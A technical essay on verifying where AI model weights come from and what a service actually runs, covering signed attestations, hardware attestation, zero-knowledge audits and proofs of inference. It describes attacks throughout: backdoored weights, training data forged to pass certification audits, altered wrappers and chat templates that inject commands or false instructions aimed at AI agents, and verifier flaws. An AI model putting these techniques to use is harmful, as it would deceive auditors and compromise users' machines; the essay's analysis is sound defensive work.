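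Model Asset Guard, hosted on GitHub by the account fraware, is a project in Lean 4, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle. Lean can be used to prove things about programs as well as protocols, so we can't tell from the language alone whether the project proves anything about signing. A proof that a program computes digests correctly would support the last step of the authenticity proof. To prove authenticity itself, the project would also have to model keys, an attacker and a consumer who accepts or rejects a release.

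## Signed claims about how weights were made

P's signed manifest ties a set of files to P but does not record how P made them. P can record that by signing an in-toto attestation about the same files.

### An attestation for a fine-tuned model

The signature on an in-toto attestation covers the subject (the files' digests), the predicate type (the kind of claim) and the predicate (the claim itself). Suppose P fine-tunes version 2 of its model on a collection of support conversations and releases the result as a separate model. P could sign this record (with the digests shortened here):

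```
subject         weights-1                  sha256 4be1…
                weights-2                  sha256 90c7…
predicate type  fine-tuning record, format 1
predicate       base model: manifest of version 2     sha256 a35d…
                dataset: support conversations        sha256 e812…
                software: training container          sha256 1f60…
                settings: 3 passes, learning rate 0.00002, seed 17
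                excluded: all messages from children
signature       P's signature on everything above
```

C can check some of these lines by hashing the downloaded weights and comparing the results with the subject, and by hashing P's earlier manifest to confirm which base model the record refers to. If P keeps the conversations private, C cannot hash them, but their digest still commits P to one dataset, so P cannot show an auditor a cleaner one later.

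However, C cannot tell from the record whether P's software turned this base model and this dataset into these weights. The line about children's messages is even harder to check, because it concerns something P left out.

### What the signature proves

In the notation used for P's release, an attestation of type T with the claim c about a file with digest d is:

```
att(P, T, d, c)  =  Crypt priv(P) ⟨T, d, c⟩
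```

One more rule adds attestations to the protocol:

9. *Attest.* If t is a trace and P is any agent, then for any T, d, c and B, the event Says P B ⟨att(P, T, d, c), cert(P, pub(P))⟩ may extend t.

An attestation has a digest where a manifest has a version number, so nobody can mistake one for the other, and the earlier lemmas still hold. The proof of the signature lemma also shows, for attestations, that if neither the CA nor P is compromised and C accepts the claim c, then P signed c.

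The theorem proves no more than this because the Attest rule places no condition on c, so P may sign a false claim. A researcher could add the condition that c is true, but then, as with the converter, the theorem would only repeat the rule's assumption. C would still need a reason to accept that assumption before believing the claim.

### Why rerunning the training is a weak check

Repeating the training to check P's claim usually gives a different digest, even when P is honest, because two runs of the same training seldom produce exactly the same weights.

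Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a difference in the last digit can spread to every weight. Two honest runs then produce digests as different as those of two unrelated models.

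P can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed, the order of the data and the software versions, and by using slower routines that always add in the same order. Someone with the same hardware may then reproduce the weights exactly. Otherwise, a checker has to accept small differences. In a method called proof of learning, P saves the weights at regular intervals, and the checker repeats a few intervals and measures how far its results are from P's. Rounding differences grow little over a short interval, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the full run.

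An attacker could exploit the tolerance, because a checker that measures the average difference might mistake an edit as small as BadEngram's for rounding error. The checker also needs P's dataset, which P may refuse to share. Even an exact match would confirm only that these data produce these weights. If ProjectDiscovery had published its training examples, anyone who repeated the training would have reproduced the backdoor.

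### Platforms that record the training

Instead of repeating the run, C can rely on someone other than P who observed it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that does the work and signs the record:

1. P uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, using a workflow that its operator has approved.
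3. The platform hashes all inputs and outputs and lists them in an in-toto link, which records the files that went into a step and the files that came out.
4. It writes an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model, and signs it along with the link.

The design's security depends on keeping P's code off the platform, because anyone who could run code during training could also falsify the record. This restriction makes the platform less flexible. The prototype handles only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, so P could not use it to fine-tune a language model.

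Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long the training lasted. That was 3% of the total time for a 13.5-second job and 0.2% for a 231-second one. These were small jobs on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing a 140 GB model would take minutes, still a small fraction of its training time.

C now has to trust the platform's operator instead of P. This is an improvement if the operator gains nothing from a flattering record, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. But a single key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge records for all of the platform's customers. P may also still be able to run code on the platform, because a model file in TensorFlow's Keras format can contain a layer that runs code when the platform loads it. The platform turns on TensorFlow's safe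 loading mode, but its designers acknowledge that this may not be enough. They also acknowledge that the platform will accept a poisoned dataset if its format is valid.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) addresses a more hostile setting, in which the company that runs the training may itself be dishonest. Atlas therefore runs the training in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. A program running alongside the training software hashes every input and output, records the operations and signs the record with a key generated in the TEE. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so C can follow the chain from a released model back to the raw data. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

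To check a model, Atlas's verification service confirms that the expected parties signed the records and compares each file's digest with its "golden value", the digest that the service accepts as good. It then uses the hardware attestations to check that the right software ran, and traces the chain as far back as C's policy requires. C has to trust this service, the maker of the processor, and the operator of the log, which also stores the golden values. If a poisoned dataset's digest gets onto the list of golden values, every later check will accept that dataset.

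Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model. Spoczynski and colleagues do not publish the individual times. They acknowledge that support for GPU attestation is limited, which is a serious gap because GPUs do nearly all the computation in training large models.

### Hardware attestation, from measurement to quote

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend hardware attestation to GPUs and to datasets too large for protected memory. Their prototype uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from its host, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with a similar protected mode. The attacker controls everything else on the machine, including the disk and the software that starts virtual machines. An attested fine-tuning run works as follows:

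1. The processor hashes the contents of the virtual machine as it creates it. The result, h_VM, is called a measurement.
2. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the GPU about the GPU's firmware and settings.
3. The PAL\*M software inside the virtual machine reads the base model, tokenizer, settings and dataset, and hashes each of them.
4. It trains the model and hashes the new weights.
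5. It passes all these digests to the processor, with the name of the operation and a challenge, which is a value that shows the result is fresh. The processor adds h_VM and protects the whole report with a MAC, using a key that software cannot read.
6. Intel's quoting enclave, a small program in its own protected area, checks the MAC and signs the contents of the report. The signed result is called a quote.

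```
quote  =  Crypt priv(QE) ⟨h_VM, operation, challenge, input digests, output digests⟩
```

The quote resembles P's fine-tuning record, with the quoting enclave QE as the signer. C's verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the digests with the files. It also has to compare h_VM with a reference value, because the processor will measure any program, including one that trains on one dataset and hashes another. Such a program would get a valid quote, and only an unexpected h_VM would reveal the fraud. Someone therefore has to examine the correct program beforehand and publish its digest.

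Datasets cause a difficulty because training software usually reads records from the disk in random order, and the attacker could change the disk after PAL\*M had hashed it. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the training uses it. An ordinary digest of these records would depend on their order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)  (mod q)

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns a record into a large number, and q is a prime of 2,048 bits. The product is the same in any order. Including the number i prevents the attacker from answering a request for record 17 with record 42. The method works only if the run reads every record exactly once. Finding another dataset with the same product would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.

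The table shows how much running time PAL\*M added. The percentages are relative to the same task on the same protected machine without PAL\*M. For tasks that used a dataset, the dataset was on disk.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
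| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Computing statistics of a dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Answering a single question with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Hashing adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the task. That hardly matters when fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it matters more when computing statistics, which takes less than 4 milliseconds. For a single question, most of the added time is spent hashing the model.

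Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide the added time by the total time instead of the original time. Even on their measure, the chat session reaches 11.39%, slightly above the 11% limit they claim for common operations.

A quote describes one run, and P may have made others. P could fine-tune and test twenty models, attest every run and publish only the best result. For questions put to a model, C can prevent P from choosing among old answers by supplying the challenge. This does not help with training that P finished before C became involved.

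### The chip maker as certificate authority

C still has to know that the key that signed a quote belongs to a genuine quoting enclave. Intel solves this with a chain of certificates. A key specific to the processor certifies the enclave's signing key, an Intel CA certifies the processor's key, and Intel's root key certifies that CA. C's verifier starts with the root key, just as it started with the CA's key for P's release. NVIDIA does the same for the key that signs the GPU's report.

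The certificate lemma therefore becomes: if Intel is uncompromised, every key with a valid chain belongs to a genuine quoting enclave. An attacker who held Intel's root key could certify their own key and use it to sign quotes for training that never took place. This attack requires the same two events as the attack with a stolen CA key.

Hardware attestation protects C less well than ordinary certificates in one respect. With certificates, someone who steals another publisher's key cannot sign as P, because C requires P's name. But C usually accepts attestation quotes from any genuine processor, so someone who extracts the keys from any one machine can forge quotes about any model until C's verifier is updated to reject that machine.

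PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. That is reasonable when P rents a machine from a cloud company that C trusts to guard it. It is a weak assumption when P attests its own training in its own building, because the party being checked then has physical access to the machine.

Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol in Tamarin, using a model with no chip maker or certificates. One rule creates the enclave's keys and gives the verifier the genuine public key, as if C had pinned it. The proof therefore assumes that the key is genuine, which the certificate lemma would have to establish. The Tamarin model also represents training as a function that the virtual machine always computes correctly.

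The published rules have a further weakness, at least when the dataset is in memory and the result is public. The verifier's rule can apply only when a fact named SignatureReady is present, and only the quoting enclave's rule creates that fact, so the verifier in the model never receives a forged quote. If a researcher added a rule that gave the spy the enclave's private key, the lemma on the authenticity of quotes would still hold, although a real verifier would accept the spy's forgeries. Paulson warned of this kind of error, which makes a theorem true for the wrong reason. PAL\*M may well be sound, since the argument for P's signature lemma should also apply to quotes. But testing that would require a verifier's rule that takes the quote from the network and relies only on the signature.

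### Proving a property of a hidden model

Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting an observer or a chip. Suppose an insurance company uses a secret model to decide claims, and an auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate. The company can combine two tools:

- A commitment is a short value that binds the company to one model without revealing it. The company cannot later claim to have committed to a different model.
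- A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about the committed model is true and reveals nothing else about the model.

In the usual procedure, the auditor sends the company a set of test cases. The company commits to its model and proves that the committed model gets at least, say, 95% of them right. Afterwards it can attach a proof to each decision to show that the same model made it. The company can also commit to its training data and prove that it trained the model on that data correctly. This last proof is slow. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, verifying a single training step of VGG11, an old and fairly small image classifier, takes about 15 minutes.

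*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest company can pass such an audit with a bad model without breaking any of the cryptography. The proof establishes that the model did well on the auditor's test cases, but the auditor wants to know how it will do on new ones. A company that sees the test cases before it commits can prepare for them.

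### Forged training data

The attack on accuracy uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions until each case reaches a leaf with a decision. Suppose the insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible. It builds its training data in two steps:

1. It includes every test case from the auditor with the correct decision.
2. For each test case and each feature, such as the claimant's age, it adds two near-copies, one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower (by an amount ε). It labels all of these "deny".

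With 1,000 test cases and 10 features, this gives 20,000 near-copies. The insurer then trains the tree normally until every leaf contains cases with only one label. Luck and colleagues prove that the tree approves a claim only if every feature is within ε of the same test case.

The proof uses the fact that the cases reaching a given leaf fill a box, since each question compares one feature with a threshold. Suppose the tree approves a claim x. Its leaf must contain a test case r, because only test cases have the label "approve". If x and r differed by ε or more in some feature, the near-copy of r shifted by ε towards x would also be in the box. But that near-copy has the label "deny", which contradicts the leaf containing only one label.

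The tree therefore performs perfectly on the audit but denies almost everyone else. The insurer cheated when it chose the data and then trained the tree correctly, so a proof of correct training does not expose the fraud.

The experiments used six standard datasets, with 1,000 test cases for five of them and 500 for the smallest. In the most striking result, a model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on new cases from the same source. The second score was worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question because this version of the attack gave the near-copies and the rest of the training data the wrong label, instead of labeling them all "deny".

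A similar attack defeats an audit of demographic parity, a measure of fairness that compares how often a model decides in favour of each of two groups. The company gives the test cases random labels, so both groups do equally well, and labels the near-copies by group. On three datasets, with sex as the attribute, the gap between the groups was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 (the maximum) afterwards. An audit that also measured accuracy would catch this version, because random labels are wrong about half the time.

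The third attack requires no knowledge of the audit. It concerns differential privacy, a way of training with added noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. In its simplest form, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most eᵃ, where a smaller a means stronger privacy. The Confidential-DPproof system lets a company prove that it added the right amount of noise, but that amount is enough only if each person has one record. If the company includes ten copies of someone's record, the limit for that person rises to e¹⁰ᵃ. For a = 1, it rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000, and the proof is still valid. The main experiments do not measure this attack.

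An auditor might try to catch forged data with a statistical test that compares the training data with the test cases. Luck and colleagues prove that a company can always pass Welch's t-test, which compares averages, by adding more copies of the test cases. With 10 features and 1,000 copies of each test case, the near-copies make up only 2% of the data. The proof covers many other statistics that one record cannot change much, but not every test. Searching for nearly identical cases with opposite labels might expose this forgery, though a company that expected the search could look for a different forgery.

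### The assumptions that failed

Of nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six are at least partly vulnerable, for different reasons:

- Three schemes for proving accuracy (one by Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN and ezDPS) do not specify when the company sees the test cases, and their designers suggest using public datasets. A company can prepare for a public dataset at leisure.
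- Confidential-PROFITT measures fairness on the company's own training data and assumes that the company commits to them honestly.
- P2NIA lets the company supply the audit data and does not prove that the decisions came from the model.
- Confidential-DPproof assumes that nobody has duplicated records.

The three that resist the attack prevent the company from tailoring its model to test data it already knows. One requires the company to commit to its model before seeing the test set, while FairProof and OATH check decisions about real customers after deployment. OATH also has an initial audit, which is vulnerable if the company chooses the audit data.

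Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is correct. As with WPA2, researchers had proved a weaker statement than the one users needed.

### Committing before the test data exist

The repair is to change the order of the steps:

1. The company commits to its model g.
2. The auditor draws n fresh test cases at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that g makes few enough errors on them.

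Because g is fixed before the auditor draws the cases, each case is an independent trial, like drawing a ball from an urn whose contents nobody can change. Standard statistics then limits how far the error rate in the sample can stray from the true one. Let t be the highest true error rate that the auditor wants to allow, and δ a margin. The auditor accepts if the error rate in the sample is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most roughly

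2e^(−2nδ²) + κ + ε(commitment)

where κ is the chance of cheating in the zero-knowledge proof and ε(commitment) the chance of opening one commitment to two different models. A model with a true error rate of t or less fails with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²), if the company is honest.

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 2%, the first term is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts up to 7% errors in the sample, and a model with a true error rate above 9% almost never passes. Halving the margin to 1% requires four times as many cases for the same certainty. The auditor also has to limit the number of attempts, because a company that could retake the audit 1,000 times with a bad model could have up to about a 49% chance of passing at least once.

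Each audit needs new test data, because the company has seen the data by the end. Reusing the test set for the next version of the model brings back the original problem. The method also does not yet work for differential privacy, which depends on the training data rather than a test set the auditor can draw. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in the data could sign their own record, so the company could prove there are no duplicates, but they leave the details to future work.

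P's release can use a simpler method because its weights are public. The signed manifest already commits P to one set of weights. An auditor can record its digest, collect new test cases, run the model on them and sign the result as an in-toto attestation whose subject is the weights. C has to trust the auditor, but P could not have trained those weights on test cases collected after the digest was recorded.

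The guarantee covers the average error rate over cases like those the auditor draws. A model with a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's can have a true error rate well below t, because the trigger phrase almost never occurs in such cases.

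## From the checked file to the running model

The theorem about P's release covers only the steps up to C accepting the files. C's software then has to load them, combine them with a prompt and display the reply, and an attacker can interfere with each of these steps. Let the event Runs C X mean that C's software runs the file X. C wants to know that P released whatever C runs, but the five rules can't establish this because none of them involves running a file.

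### Templates and scripts outside the signature

A template usually inserts a user's words into a longer prompt before they reach the weights, a script may edit the reply, and a settings file can control both. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves the weights alone and changes only the settings file and the script around the model, called a wrapper.

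The altered wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker. Before returning a reply, the wrapper uses a secret key to check the marker against a value in the settings file, and checks its own digest against a second value there. If both match, it changes the reply; otherwise it returns the reply unchanged. Someone who reads the settings file sees only digests, and someone who tests a copy without the key sees normal behaviour.

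Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen models with harmless changes, such as an added banner. On the five most recent models, the change succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases. When a Sigstore signature protected the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases. A check of the weights neither reads the wrapper nor filters its output, so the drop is odd. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to how each task displays, parses or filters text, so the figures do not mean that partial signing stops a fifth of attacks. Scores on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions fell by less than one percentage point, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

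In the notation for P's release, let T be the genuine wrapper and T\* the altered one. If P signs only the weights W, the attack is:

```
Says P B    ⟨W, T, sig(P, n, v, Hash W), cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Says Spy C  ⟨W, T*, sig(P, n, v, Hash W), cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Notes C     ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩
```

The theorem holds because P did release W, even though C runs W with T\*. If P signs Hash ⟨W, T⟩ instead, C computes Hash ⟨W, T\*⟩, finds a different digest and rejects the release. Arif and colleagues therefore conclude that signing the whole bundle prevents the attack by construction. This holds if C requires P's signature specifically. They add that open model hubs rarely sign this way because developers treat templates and settings as freely editable text.

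The attack is also limited in practice because the secret key has to be on the machine that runs the wrapper, for instance in its configuration. An attacker who can only publish files would need someone to put it there. The attack is simpler without a secret key, but inspection is more likely to expose it.

For wrappers that change after release, the researchers propose a filter that hashes the wrapper when the model runs, compares the result with a trusted digest and records which wrapper produced each reply. To tolerate changes in formatting, the filter removes comments and shortens every run of spaces to one before hashing. But indentation in Python determines which commands belong to a condition, so two Python wrappers that behave differently could have the same digest. OMS avoids this problem by hashing the exact bytes.

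### Between the check and the load

Even a complete manifest protects C only if C runs the same files it checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running image generators and similar models, which has about seven million downloads a month. A model repository can include its own Python code, and a setting named `trust_remote_code` should stop that code from running without the user's consent. The library applied this check to a configuration file it fetched in one web request, then loaded the model with a second request, and the repository could change between the two.

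Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds and found that it occurred only on a user's first download of a model. For a repository with 100,000 first downloads a day, an average of 0.35 downloads would be in the gap at any moment. A single change would therefore often harm nobody, but Zafran noted that an attacker targeting a popular repository could succeed statistically.

Other flaws did not depend on timing. In one, the check and the loader looked for custom code in different ways, so the loader found code that the check missed. Another skipped the check for models already on the user's disk, so downloading the model first was not a safe workaround. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check into the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

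A safe loader follows this rule:

10. *Load.* If t is a trace that contains Notes C ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩, then Runs C W may extend t.

With this rule, the theorem extends to everything that C runs. A loader that checks a name and then fetches the file again follows a looser rule, under which C runs whatever arrives the second time:

```
Notes C     ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩
Says Spy C  X
Runs C      X
```

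The sample code by Spoczynski and Melara has the same weakness on a local disk. To follow the strict rule, a program has to hash and load the same copy in memory. A 140 GB model may not fit in memory at once, but the OMS library can list a separate digest for each 1 GB shard. A loader could then read one shard, check its digest and use the shard before reading the next.

### Bytes that the loader ignores or interprets

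GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, packs weights, settings and the chat template into one file. In November 2026 a security researcher known as Root0ne published a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, 226,310 of which contained GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads between them.

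An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of them, advertised as "uncensored" models. Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last tensor, where loaders such as llama.cpp and Ollama stop reading. The program could not start by itself and had no effect on the model's answers. Mir2k later changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command. Anyone who ran the command would start the hidden program, which gave its operator remote control of the computer.

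The other three repositories, from an account named timdedid, held copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their templates inserted false instructions whenever the user's message contained a common phrase, and they targeted AI agents that can run commands. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama's site when Faisal wrote. The researcher's scanner looks for extra bytes and examines templates, so its count does not cover poisoned weights.

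Mir2k could have signed these files, just as ProjectDiscovery could have signed its backdoored model. The signature would have covered the hidden program and the template, but it would have shown only that the files came from whoever controlled Mir2k's key or login. It could still have helped someone who reviewed the first upload and kept its digest, because changing the template later would have changed the digest. With Sigstore, the log would also have contained a dated entry for each signed version.

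A consumer who required the original developer's signature would have rejected all five models. But an "uncensored" model is by definition someone else's modification, so people who want one cannot require that signature.

This case also shows why P should sign the whole file. Let weights(F) be the tensors that a loader extracts from the file F. Many files can contain the same tensors, so a signature on weights(F) alone stays valid if an attacker appends a program or replaces the template. Sharif's draft on model lifecycle attestation does not rule out these changes.

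### Models that C can reach only through a service

Many models are available only through their provider's servers. C sends a prompt x and receives a reply y, but never has a file to hash. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model, and an intruder on the server could alter the reply. An auditor also needs to know whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI.

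C wants y = F(W, x, r) to hold, where F is the model's calculation, W its weights and r the random numbers used to choose among likely words. The provider could sign a receipt for each reply, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". C therefore needs evidence from the hardware or from the calculation itself.

### Hardware that controls the weights

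Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use hardware attestation to show which program is running a language model. They trust the chip maker and leave side-channel attacks outside their threat model. The program's digest does not identify the weights, so the attestation must also include a digest of the weights, as PAL\*M's does. It must also cover C's connection or the reply, because otherwise the provider could show C an attested machine and answer from another.

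The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard from the company OPAQUE, uses attestation mainly to protect P. It is meant for publishers who let customers run valuable weights on the customers' own infrastructure. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works:

1. P supplies the weights in encrypted form and signs the conditions for decrypting them.
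2. The program that will run the model asks a server, the key broker, for a single-use challenge.
3. The processor, and the GPU if P requires it, produce attestations tied to the challenge, a measurement of the program and a key for receiving secrets.
4. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
5. If everything meets P's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested program can open.

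This assures P that the weights are decrypted only in an environment P approved. C learns much less, because a provider can run the approved program and still send C's prompt to a cheaper model on another machine.

OPAQUE supplies 91 tests in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They check the protocol's logic using made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU attestations, so a program that passes may still mishandle a real report from an NVIDIA GPU. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a builder would have to repeat such a test on the machines it plans to use. No test of the protocol can help against an attacker who has extracted a key from a chip, because that attacker's signatures are valid.

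Companies already use attestation in this way. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's attestation with "internal reference values". Unless Google publishes these values, a user cannot repeat the comparison. The system includes a protected platform for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This weakens Song's objection that attestation does not extend to them.

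### Checking a random part of the calculation

C can avoid trusting the chip maker by checking the arithmetic. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small random part of it:

1. The server runs the model and commits, with a hash tree, to the activation aᵢ of every neuron i (the number that the neuron outputs).
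2. C picks a random neuron j in the last layer. The server reveals aⱼ, the activations that feed into j and the weights wᵢⱼ on those connections, with proofs that they match the commitments.
3. C checks that aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ), where φ is the model's fixed activation function.
4. C picks one of the neurons that feed into j and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which C knows.

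The researchers first considered checking single neurons at random. But when a server used another model, the errors usually appeared only in late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often miss the substitution. A path from output to input passes through every layer, so checking one includes the late layers.

The server produces this evidence in milliseconds, whereas earlier cryptographic proofs took minutes. But C gets a weaker guarantee, called "other-model soundness": C can detect a server that used a substantially different model. The guarantee depends on a statistical property, which the team tested on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B. Several natural ways of forging the activations failed in these experiments, but the team only conjectures that forgery is hard in general.

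The guarantee does not cover, for example, a server that changes one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after it correctly. Only one equation is then false, and a path through neurons chosen uniformly at random will reach it about once in 4,096 attempts. The method also reveals activations and weights, so a provider with a secret model could not use it as it stands.

Song's FlashProve-Next also samples the calculation but aims to hide the weights, and it works with the ordinary floating-point arithmetic that providers use. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss the errors with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song allows a dishonest provider 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants its total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, so k has to satisfy

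2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

For σ = 0.5, this requires 104 samples, and for σ = 0.1 about 685. Song uses slightly more samples in each of three groups. The default is σ = 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the calculation in every reply. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, affects far more than half of the calculation.

### Proving the whole calculation

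A full proof can expose even one wrong number, although its verifier also makes only a limited number of random checks. This works because the prover first encodes its n numbers as a polynomial of degree below n and commits to the polynomial's values at 2n points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than n − 1 points, so changing a single number changes more than half of the values. One random query misses the change with a probability below 1/2, and 100 queries miss it with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Further tests check that the values come from such a polynomial and that the numbers satisfy the model's equations.

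Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and is needed only once per model. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the units in which models process text) is about 19 MB. C can check the proof in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, and the proof does not reveal the weights.

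*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a default FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next after the given text. It does not prove that the model wrote the whole reply. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone cut short as a valid shorter reply. Solberg works on a rival system, but *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) also reports that the main benchmark checked one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of the reply but also accepts tokens that were not the model's first choice.

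FlashProve proves statements about an integer version of the model, because floating-point results can change with the order of additions. According to Solberg, the integer and floating-point versions differ in their first choice of token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the 6.8% rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the integer version's first choice at every position. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer version.

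The FlashProve team used Lean to prove the protocol's security properties, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The prover has not been formally verified. A bug in it could reveal the weights, because hiding them depends on the prover following the protocol. Such a bug could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because soundness holds for any prover.

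Solberg's own system, Sable, proves more about each reply. It covers every generated token, the decision to stop, and any random sampling, which uses random numbers that the provider cannot choose freely. Sable computes modulo a 31-bit prime p, so it must also prove that no intermediate value is too large. Otherwise a wrong result that differed from the right one by p would pass. Sable suits open-weight models because its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely.

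For such models, Sable can connect P's signature to a reply from a service. C, or an auditor C trusts, checks P's signed manifest, converts the weights with Sable's deterministic program and computes the root of a hash tree over the result. C can then check any provider's proofs against that root without trusting a chip maker. But the integer version is less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, its first choice matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions.

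| Method | What it guarantees | Cost | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a digest of the weights | The attested program loaded these weights | 13% more time for a chat session with PAL\*M | The chip maker, and keys that nobody has extracted |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The weights are decrypted only where P allows it | Approved hardware and a key broker | The same, and an honest broker |
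| Anchuri and colleagues | The server did not use a substantially different model | Milliseconds per proof | Measured differences between models, and the difficulty of forging activations |
| Song | Errors and rule-breaking tokens stay below set limits | 450 seconds of GPU time in a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Correct rounding limits for the provider's software |
| FlashProve | By default, one token is the integer model's first choice | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving | Secure cryptography and a correct verifier |
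| Sable | The integer model produced the whole reply | 41 to 50 times the time of the inference | Secure cryptography and a correct verifier |

A script like the wrapper that Arif and colleagues altered can still change a reply after the model produces it. With a proof of the whole reply, C can detect this by comparing the proven tokens with the text on the screen. Attestation covers the script only if it runs inside the attested program. A provider can also add hidden instructions to C's prompt before the model sees it. FlashProve-Next makes the provider commit to its hidden prompts in advance, so the provider cannot replace them unnoticed, but C still does not learn what they contain.

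## Whether anyone checks, and whether the checker is correct

Every guarantee so far, from P's signature on its files to a proof about a model's reply, assumes that C runs a verifier and tells it whose signature to look for, and that the verifier carries out all the checks in the proof. Real verifiers have skipped some of these checks.

### Checks that verifiers skipped

Sigstore's clients, the programs that sign and verify, include the command-line tool Cosign and libraries for Java, JavaScript, Go and Python. Since 2022, all five have had published flaws that made them accept something they should have rejected. Such a flaw affects model weights whenever model-signing software relies on the flawed client.

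One flaw in Cosign removed the benefit of the public log. According to OSV's *BIT-cosign-2026-22703* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Cosign could accept a bundle whose log entry had nothing to do with the artifact. Suppose an attacker has taken over P's account and signed altered weights W\*. The attacker attaches the log entry for some harmless file, and the verifier then does only half of its work:

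```
the log contains the entry e                          checked
e records the digest of W*, the signature and the key  not checked
```

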